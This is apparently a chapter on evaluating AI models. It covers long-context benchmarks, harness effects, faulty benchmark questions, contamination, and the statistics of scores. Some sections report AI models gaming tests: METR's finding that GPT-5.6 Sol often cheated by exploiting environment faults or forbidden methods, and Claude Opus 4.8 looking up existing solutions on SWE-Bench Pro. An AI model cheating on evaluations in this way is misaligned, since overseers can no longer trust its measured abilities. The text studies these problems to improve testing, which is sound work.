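Huang and colleagues used ATLAS, their set of long-input tests, to test 26 models at eight input lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens. They report one score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to one million. Each score combines a model's results across its range, with wider gaps between the tested lengths counting for more. In the longer-range score, the tests at 512,000 and one million tokens together make up about 63% of the result for most abilities.

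All 26 models had lower overall scores for lengths up to a million tokens than for lengths up to 128,000, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5% of its score, while GLM-4.7, running without step-by-step reasoning, lost 60.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the shorter range and Claude Opus 4.6 on the longer one.

GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place to eighth. Its overall score of 58.20 for the longer range is a poor description of its abilities, which varied widely by task. It scored 97.96 at learning from examples in the input, but its score fell from 88.21 to 47.31 for retrieving passages and from 74.87 to 30.51 for answering questions from documents.

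Drops like these can occur because a text is too long for the model to accept, rather than because the model loses track of it. Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of inputs that were too long. Claude Opus 4.5's overall score fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, and they warn that sudden drops of this kind combine real weakness with the effect of inputs that did not fit. The low score matters to someone with a very long document either way, but it does not refute anything the developer claimed if the inputs exceeded the advertised limit.

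Testing only at 128,000 tokens would have cost 14.5% as much and ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.977. This would be a reasonable way to choose models for further testing, but it would miss every drop in performance beyond that length.

### Length, distraction and scattered evidence

A model might do worse on a long input because it cannot find the relevant passage, because other text distracts it, or because of the length itself. Dhara and Sheth lengthened their inputs with passages from other questions, so distraction increased with length. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these causes by changing one feature at a time.

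In one study, researchers took short problems, put the necessary information at the beginning and the question at the end, and filled the space between them with essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the information and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B copied both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. It did so equally often with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering the questions fell by 24.2% with the long ones.

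Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which should distract a model very little. On a task that required adding up three numbers from a list of 50, Llama's accuracy still fell by 48%. Next they blocked the model from using the filler in its calculations, so that only the distance between the information and the question changed. Accuracy on the same task fell from 97% to 47%. Finally, they moved the blank spaces to the start, so that the information came right before the question. Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20% on some tasks.

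They conclude that length alone can lower accuracy. There is strong evidence that finding the passage is not the only problem for Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, but it is less clear that length is the cause. Blocking the filler to remove the distraction left the distance unchanged. Moving the spaces removed the distance, but the input still contained thousands of blanks, which a model would rarely see in training. A model that can copy a passage when asked may also fail to use it when solving the problem.

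The effect of length varied by model and task. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost no accuracy on the sums but dropped 7.0 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. For models that do worse on long inputs, a simple remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem in a new, short input. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%.

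Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, asked what else makes long inputs hard. They collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and measured three properties of each:

- *Scope* is the share of the text that contains evidence for the answer.
- *Dispersion* is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first piece of evidence and the last.
- *Depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain of reasoning that leads to the answer.

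Suppose the answer depends on two 500-token clauses in a 100,000-token archive, one beginning at token 10,000 and the other ending at token 60,000. The scope is 1%. Of the 99,000 tokens that are not evidence, 49,000 lie between the clauses, so the dispersion is 0.49. If the model must look up a date in each clause and then compare the dates, the depth is two, because the lookups don't depend on each other and count as one step.

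Qin and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Among questions from the same source, they compared those at the 25th and 75th percentiles of length, scope, depth and dispersion, holding the other properties constant each time. Scores were lower at the 75th percentile, by 2.14 points for scope, 1.66 for length, 1.60 for depth and 1.10 for dispersion. The drop for longer texts was 2.01 points when the evidence was widely scattered and 1.13 when dispersion was low.

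The paper's summary says performance on scattered evidence falls "sharply" with length, a strong word for a difference of less than one point. Scope and dispersion had a larger combined effect, however. Questions low in both scored 3.6 points above average, while questions high in both scored 2.9 points below. The pattern varied by model, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better on questions with more evidence.

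The researchers compared existing questions rather than altering them, so questions with scattered evidence may also have been harder for other reasons. The measure of depth is also rough, since the two language models that independently worked out the steps for each question agreed on the depth only 65.6% of the time. Still, the results are evidence against treating input length as a sufficient measure of difficulty. Two benchmarks with inputs of the same length can give very different impressions of a model if one asks for single facts and the other for comparisons across a whole archive.

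### How the verdict depends on the tasks and the threshold

ATLAS combines three groups of tests: artificial tasks such as retrieval, more realistic work such as answering questions from documents, and questions that keep their original length. These are the scores of the three leading models for lengths up to a million tokens.

| Model | Artificial tasks | Realistic tasks | Original-length questions | Overall |
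|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.19 | 63.99 | 71.72 | 70.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.25 | 66.41 | 73.37 | 68.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.64 | 56.32 | 72.49 | 67.77 |

Claude Opus 4.6 comes first overall but leads in none of the three groups. Someone who cared only about the artificial tasks would choose GPT-5.5, and someone who cared only about the realistic ones would choose Gemini 3.1 Pro. These leads are small enough that chance could explain them, but GPT-5.5 trails Gemini by ten points on the realistic tasks, a gap too large for chance to explain.

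The threshold matters just as much. If "works up to a million tokens" means that a model keeps at least 80% of the overall score it had for lengths up to 128,000 tokens, nine of the 26 models pass. At 90%, only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 pass. But the original-length questions make up a third of the overall score and are the same in both ranges, so every drop looks smaller. No model kept 90% of its score on either the artificial or the realistic tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 13% on the artificial tasks and 12% on the realistic ones.

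Newer models may do better. ATLAS tests retrieval with a version of OpenAI-MRCR that has eight identical requests, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's own eight-request test at lengths between 512,000 and one million tokens. That is good evidence that the best models now retrieve better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but much weaker evidence that Astra can answer questions from a million tokens of documents, because models that retrieve well do not always do well at realistic work.

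## Checking that a pass or a failure is real

In the law firm's invented results, the model got only 55% of the sums right in long German contracts. It may be unable to add up such payments, but it may also have run out of room for its working, or written "1.250,00", as Germans do, when the scoring program accepted only "1,250.00". A *false failure* is a failure by a model that has the capability being tested. A *false pass* is a success that does not come from that capability, for example because the answer was in the model's training data. Asking more questions of the same kind corrects neither error, so the tester has to look for the cause.

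### Why a capable model can fail

| Cause | How it shows in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prompt | Scores differ widely between prompts that ask for the same thing | Try several prompts, including one with worked examples |
| Missing tools or memory | The model repeats steps or loses track of what it found earlier | Add the tool or the memory and compare |
| Short budget | Many attempts reach the limit without an answer | Raise the limit until the score stops rising |
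| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |
| Strict answer format | The scoring program rejects answers that a person would accept | Have a person read a sample of the failures |
| Faulty question | Strong models agree on an answer that differs from the official one | Have experts solve the question without seeing the official answer |

A weak prompt can hide most of what a model can do. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes an early test of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM solved 17.9% of the school maths problems in GSM8K with standard prompting, and 56.9% when the prompt included examples worked out step by step. The examples helped little or did harm on problems that needed only one calculation, so PaLM's main difficulty had been with multi-step problems. Developers now train many models to write out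 their reasoning without such examples, so this kind of false failure is probably rarer.

A model can lose points because of format rules or limits on time and tokens, even when its mathematics is right. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* requires each answer to be a short program that takes no inputs, prints nothing, contains no comments and runs within 30 seconds. The model has to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the attempt ends at a million. A missing answer scores zero, just like a wrong one. Epoch tells the models all this in advance, but anyone using the scores to judge mathematical ability should still find out how many of the zeros came from wrong mathematics.

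In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model had solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when prompted to use Python. Epoch got only 11% with its own harness. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* cites this gap as a sign that *elicitation* matters, meaning the effort to get a model to perform at its best. But such gaps can have other causes. OpenAI had claimed more than 25% for its larger o3 model, and Epoch later measured about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* explains that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the set of problems had changed between the two tests.

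Refusals matter most in tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. But if the claim is about how the released product behaves, a refusal is a real result, and the tester should use that version.

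### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The harness can matter even more than the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

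OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, also found a large effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on unpublished games. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

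| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depended heavily on reasoning effort in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra's lowest score was 34 points above its best Standard score. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, $18,817 compared with $26,098.

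Which score to use depends on whether the claim concerns the model or the whole system. The right score for comparing Astra with other models under identical conditions is 62.7%, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The 99.9% score is better for a claim about what a customer can achieve with Astra and the features OpenAI sells with it.

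The choice of harness is less obvious for a claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar games. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them in the Standard harness. But the Provider Adapter gave Astra no hints about the games. It preserved the model's own earlier thinking, and the people who set the baseline could also remember what they had just been thinking. So for this claim, many of Astra's failures in the Standard harness look like false failures.

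Other harnesses contribute more. In a setup called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs, and it built maze solvers and planning tools for individual games. The human players had nothing similar, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. That refutes a claim that no system built on Opus 5 can finish the games. A tester would have to examine how much of the solving Nvidia's software did before crediting the model alone.

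### What a claim of inability requires

Before OpenAI changed the two settings, Sol's results suggested that it could barely learn a new game. Readers can judge whether a tester tried hard enough to get a model to succeed only if the tester documents the attempt. A useful record would include:

- the version of the model, its settings, and its tools and memory
- every prompt the tester tried, with its score on practice questions
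- the number of attempts per question, the budget for each, and how many ran out
- the number of refusals and of answers in the wrong format
- what a person found when reading a sample of the failures

The practice questions should be separate from the final test. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester tries each one on a different set of 100 questions. The best of them will score about 59% by luck alone. Choosing a prompt on practice questions and then measuring it on fresh ones removes this boost from luck.

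A claim that a model cannot do a task is more convincing when better prompts, more tools and larger budgets no longer raise its score. Even then, the evidence shows only that the model could not do the task under the conditions tried. Most scores are published without even the basic test settings, so few published failures support a general claim of inability. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

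### Faulty questions

Elicitation doesn't help if the official answer is wrong or the scoring is unfair. In SWE-bench, a model gets a description of a problem in real open-source software and must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these tasks, three experts per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the 500 tasks were faulty after all. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In one task, the tests called a function by a name the description didn't give, so a working solution that used another name failed. Other tests covered more than the description did. For example, one task described only one of three problems, but its tests checked all three.

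In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Epoch found errors in FrontierMath, too, and released a corrected version on 12 June.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used statistics to look for wrong official answers. Normally, more capable models are more likely to give the official answer. If they are *less* likely to give it, that answer is probably wrong. Land and Bikel fitted both patterns to each question and flagged those where the reversed pattern fitted better. In one flagged question, about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

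| What the auditors examined | Share they judged faulty | Who checked, and their interest |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently | 59.4% of the 138 | At least six engineers per task, for OpenAI, which created this version and whose models take the test |
| SWE-Bench Pro: 731 tasks screened by software, 286 examined closely | 27.4% of the 731 according to AI agents supervised by a researcher, 34.1% according to engineers | OpenAI, whose models take the test |
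| FrontierMath: all 350 problems | 42% | Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark and developed it with OpenAI's money |
| Seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions, using the answers of 114 models | 81% of the 874 flagged questions were wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the others | Land and Bikel, who work for the AI company Writer, with GPT-5.4 as the judge |

These error rates are not comparable, because OpenAI deliberately audited the Verified tasks that o3 had trouble with, where faults are most likely. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks it did not audit may contain more faults. Land and Bikel's figures imply that roughly 6% or 7% of their questions were wrong or debatable. Their judge was a language model, though, and a correct official answer can look wrong if strong models make the same mistake. Their method is best for deciding which questions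 a person should check first. GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions as mislabelled.

OpenAI benefits if people blame its models' failures on the test, but an outsider had reached a similar conclusion months before it did. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post written the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. In one task, the tests required the software to treat "is not one of" as if it meant "is one of", so only a wrong solution could pass. A reader who had audited the whole set commented that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable.

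However, the most common fault that independent audit found was overly lenient tests, which produce false passes. One task was to let people register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one and so never checked the new feature. OpenAI's engineers named insufficient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while its AI agents did so in 4.1%.

The errors in FrontierMath seem to have caused mostly false failures. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch found scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The old version therefore still ranked models reasonably well, but gave a poor estimate of how many problems each could solve.

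### Passes on tasks that should be nearly impossible

Faulty questions can also expose false passes. In its July audit, OpenAI cites a score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, or 587 passes. OpenAI's engineers had judged 249 of the tasks broken, leaving 482, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Insufficient tests were the main problem in about 69 of these, so at least 36 passes were on tasks with a different main fault, such as an unstated requirement. A model can meet an unstated requirement by luck or by studying the surrounding code, but also by remembering the official solution.

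OpenAI found evidence of such memories when it audited SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced that setting.

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. It is one of four common causes of false passes.

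| Cause | How it shows in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The score falls on new questions of the same kind, or the model recalls details that nobody gave it | Use new, recent or private questions |
| Guessing | The score is close to what chance predicts, or the reasoning does not lead to the answer | Ask for free answers, and inspect the reasoning |
| Shortcut in the question | The model succeeds without the information it should need | Remove that information and run the test again |
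| Breaking the rules | Records of the attempt reveal a forbidden method | Close the loophole and run the test again |

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how contamination happens. Developers collect training text from the web, which includes benchmark files as well as blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the solutions. They may train a model on exercises that resemble a benchmark, and some add the test questions on purpose to raise their scores. Searching the training data for exact copies of the questions misses paraphrases and translations.

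Outsiders usually cannot search that data, so they question the model instead. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. This is good evidence of contamination, although GPT-5 had been given the solutions and might have revealed parts of them. OpenAI tried to rule this out with a second check. The published examples do not show how much contamination raised the models' scores.

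Agreement with a test's wrong answers is another warning sign. Most reward models, which developers train to judge other models' responses, chose the incorrect official answer to Land and Bikel's mislabelled questions about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 chose it 78% of the time. Its training data may have included the questions, or its makers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of test.

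None of these methods can show for certain that a model is free of contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which found no detection method that was consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. A test with new questions is more informative, because it measures how much of the performance remains without the questions the model may have seen in training.

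### How much contamination raises scores

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems written to match those in GSM8K. With one of the paper's prompts, the largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, from 82.0% on the old problems to 74.6% on the new ones, for a version of Mistral 7B trained for mathematics. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 90.8% to 87.3%. Llama 3 8B fell from 77.4% to 75.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. Contamination may have added a few points to some scores, but these models could still solve most of the problems they had never seen.

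Deliberately training a model on a test can raise its score even more. *CoEval* (2026) trained a tiny model with 0.5 billion parameters to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then answered all of them correctly, while GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the tiny model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. The tiny model's fall from 100% to 74% is too large to be luck, although GPT-4o mini's seven-point lead could be, given how few new questions there were.

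*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, also reports deliberately contaminating one of them with test questions. The model's average score matched those of leading models of a similar kind but did not drastically exceed them, so an ordinary-looking score does not prove that a model is uncontaminated. The benefit shrank as the number of test questions grew, and when they made up over 75% of the data in the final stage of training, the model memorised them.

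The effect of contamination on rankings is less settled. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports leaked test questions even in publicly released base models, the unspecialised models on which other developers build. Giving no credit for the leaked questions substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking. That correction is probably too harsh, since a model may have been able to solve some of those questions anyway. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, notes that the same overlap between training data and test questions does not help every model equally, and that inflated scores need not change the order of a leaderboard. Contamination still matters to a tester who needs the actual success rate, even if the ranking seems unaffected.

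### New, recent and private questions

New questions have to be as hard as the old ones, or a drop in the score will be misleading. One way to check is to also test a model released before the old questions were published, which cannot have seen either set. Suppose a new model scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, while the older model scores 60% and 55%. Then perhaps half of the new model's ten-point drop comes from harder questions.

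Writing good new questions takes a lot of work, and so does grading the answers. For a challenge called First Proof in February 2026, 11 mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research and withheld the solutions until the deadline passed. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that leading AI systems confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two of the proofs passed expert review. OpenAI thought that at least six of its own attempts, made with an unreleased model, were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI's staff had also worked alongside outside mathematicians, although the rules required every mathematical idea to come from the AI, so even with new problems it was uncertain whether a given success was the model's own.

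Some benchmarks instead add recently published questions at regular intervals. A document written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data, but its contents may still be old. A lease signed last month probably repeats clauses that landlords have used for decades, and a model could answer questions about them from memory. *Uncheatable Eval* warns that a recent date alone does not make a test set clean.

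A third option is to keep the questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, publishes a leaderboard and a few examples but not the test itself, which makes its results somewhat harder to reproduce. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. FrontierMath's problems are almost all private, and 42% of them were corrected only after more than a year. Secrecy is also incomplete. OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the FrontierMath problems, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted test sets can reach new models indirectly, for instance when developers train one model on the output of another.

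### Guessing and shortcuts

If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 70% then means it knows about 60% of the answers. This correction for guessing is too small if the model can rule out some of the wrong options.

Asking for a free-form answer makes guessing harder but not impossible. When FrontierMath appeared in 2024, its makers noted that a few simple simulations were enough to guess the answer to one problem. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes them as saying that such guesses could not work on most problems, because the models scored so poorly. No model got more than 2% at the time. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on the hardest tier, according to OpenAI, so low scores are no longer a reason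 to rule out guessing. The high score isn't evidence that Astra guesses, but someone would have to read its solutions to find out.

The easiest way to find shortcuts is to remove information that a model should need to answer correctly. A tester can delete the questions from a multiple-choice test, leaving only the options. With 400 questions and four options each, a model should get about 25% right by guessing, give or take four points. A score of 40% would mean that the options contain clues or that they were in the model's training data. The law firm could delete the clause that states a lease's notice period, then ask the model for that period. If the model answers "30 days", it is relying on what leases usually say.

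The same check works when models can look up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research organisation Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after it found models copying existing solutions from the projects' own records. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, relays a test by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and competing models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, and Cursor judged that the model had looked up the solution in 63% of its successes. The score fell to 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to the solutions.

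If these figures are right and cover the same attempts, Opus had looked up solutions for about 55% of all tasks, but its score dropped by only 14 points. It could apparently solve most of those tasks by itself. When a pass is false, that attempt is no evidence either way about whether the model has the capability.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of breaking the rules

METR summarises a model's ability to work independently as a *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tests include over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

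When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
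|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate far outside the reliable range |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person a day. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those four attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The estimated time horizon would be below a day in the first case, about a day in the second and longer than a day in the third. METR has few tasks longer than a day, so the third estimate depends on extending a curve beyond the data and can reach hundreds of hours. Leaving out Sol's cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most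 informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval was so wide.

Cheating should count as failure when the claim is that Sol completes tasks as instructed. For a claim about what Sol *could* do, each of the three rules makes a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Leaving those attempts out assumes that Sol would have done about as well on them as on the rest, but a model may cheat most when a task is too hard for it.

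METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on long-term trends and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

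To find out what Sol can do without cheating, a tester would have to fix the faults in the environment, state the rules more clearly and rerun the affected tasks. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions influences how often a model cheats, so clearer rules alone might help. Testers should also decide how to score cheating before they see any results, because that choice changed Sol's estimate more than twentyfold.

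## Combining the results and reaching a verdict

Even after a tester has dealt with the false passes and false failures, a different random draw of questions would have given slightly different scores. The tester has to estimate the size of this variation before comparing a score with the threshold in a claim. Most of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed omitted this estimate.

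### How much luck can change a score

Suppose a model gets 80% of 400 randomly drawn questions right. The *standard error* is the typical distance between such a score and the model's true success rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for questions marked right or wrong, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions. In this example, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so the result is 80% ± 3.9 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

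This margin applies to the larger pool of questions from which the 400 were drawn. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards institute, calls accuracy on that pool *generalized accuracy* and accuracy on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy*. Someone who cares only about the fixed set can ignore the chance involved in selecting the questions and allow only for randomness in the model's answers, which gives a narrower margin. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is no good evidence that they differ on similar questions. A law firm that will ask new questions every day needs the wider margin.

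Asking each question several times reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The tester should average the scores for each question before calculating the standard error, because 400 questions asked four times are not 1,600 independent questions.

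How much repeating questions helps depends on the task. NIST evaluated 22 models, and a subset of them averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On word problems about tables, the models' performance varied more between questions but was fairly consistent when a question was repeated. Their performance was less consistent across repeats when they judged whether arguments were valid, so repeated runs would help more on that task.

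### Questions that come in groups

If the firm's 400 questions cover 80 contracts, with five questions on each, a badly scanned contract could spoil five answers at once. Survey statisticians account for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per group and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between results in the same group. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 2.2, about 1.5, so the margin of error widens from 3.9 points to 5.8. The 400 questions therefore give about as much precision as 182 independent ones.

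Miller compared the two calculations on real results from Anthropic models. For DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large when he allowed for the groups. For RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics benchmark built from templates. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across sets when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

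A test with very few groups contains little information about how much groups differ. Qiu tried the standard remedy, which calculates intervals by resampling whole groups from the test itself, on sets of 40 SWE-bench tasks. The intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when all 40 tasks came from two software projects, and never when they came from one. When Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier results and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly, 94% to 95% of them contained the true score. It is simpler to avoid the problem by using more groups. The firm would learn more from one question about each of 400 contracts than from five about each of 80.

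### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 84% of the 400 questions right and model B gets 80%. If the firm treats these as results from separate tests, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the models' squared standard errors, or 2.7 points. The margin of error is then 5.3 points, so A's four-point lead could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions, so the firm can compare them one question at a time.

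| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 308 | 28 |
| A wrong | 12 | 52 |

The models had the same result on 360 questions. A won 28 of the other 40 and B won 12. To calculate the standard error, the firm gives each question a difference of +1, 0 or −1, divides the variance of these differences by 400 and takes the square root. This gives 1.6 points, so A's lead is 4 ± 3.1 points and probably real. Miller calls the extra precision "free" because it requires no more questions, but a reader who has only the two total scores can't calculate this standard error.

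Even a paired test needs many questions to detect a small lead. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. In another of his examples, a test of 198 questions can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points if each model answers each question once. Having each model answer ten times lowers that threshold to 7.5 points, which is still larger than many of the leads that companies advertise.

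### Small tests and claims of inability

If a model gets all 20 questions in a small test right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model could never fail. With 19 right, the 95% interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated thousands of tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, slightly less often than they should, and the formula did worse on smaller tests.

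One recommended choice is the Wilson interval, which contains every success rate that would make the observed score reasonably likely. Another is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible. For 20 right answers out of 20, both 95% intervals start at about 84%, with the Wilson interval ending at 100% and the Bayesian one just below. For 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 76% to 99%.

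The same problem affects claims that a model cannot do something. If a model fails all 60 attempts, the natural estimate of its success rate is zero, but a model that succeeds 5% of the time would also fail 60 independent attempts about 5% of the time. By a rule of thumb called the *rule of three*, if a model has no successes in *n* independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

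A 5% success rate can matter a great deal, because someone who could let such a model try 20 times to break into a computer system would have a 64% chance of at least one success. To lower the limit to 0.5%, a tester would need about 600 failures in a row. The rule also assumes that the tries are independent, and five attempts at each of 12 problems are not 60 independent tries. It covers only the prompts, tools and budgets that the tester used.

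### False alarms in a broad set of tests

The more tests a set contains, the more likely it is that at least one will produce a striking result by chance. Suppose the firm compares a new version of its model with the old one on 40 independent tasks, and the two versions are equally good at all of them. At the usual 5% level, each test still has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. On average, two of the 40 tests would give false alarms, and the firm might wrongly conclude that the new version had become worse at leases.

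The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a difference counts only if its *p-value* is below 0.00125. The p-value is the probability that two equally good models would differ by at least that much. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but the firm will miss more real changes, because a difference now has to be about 3.2 standard errors to count, instead of 2.

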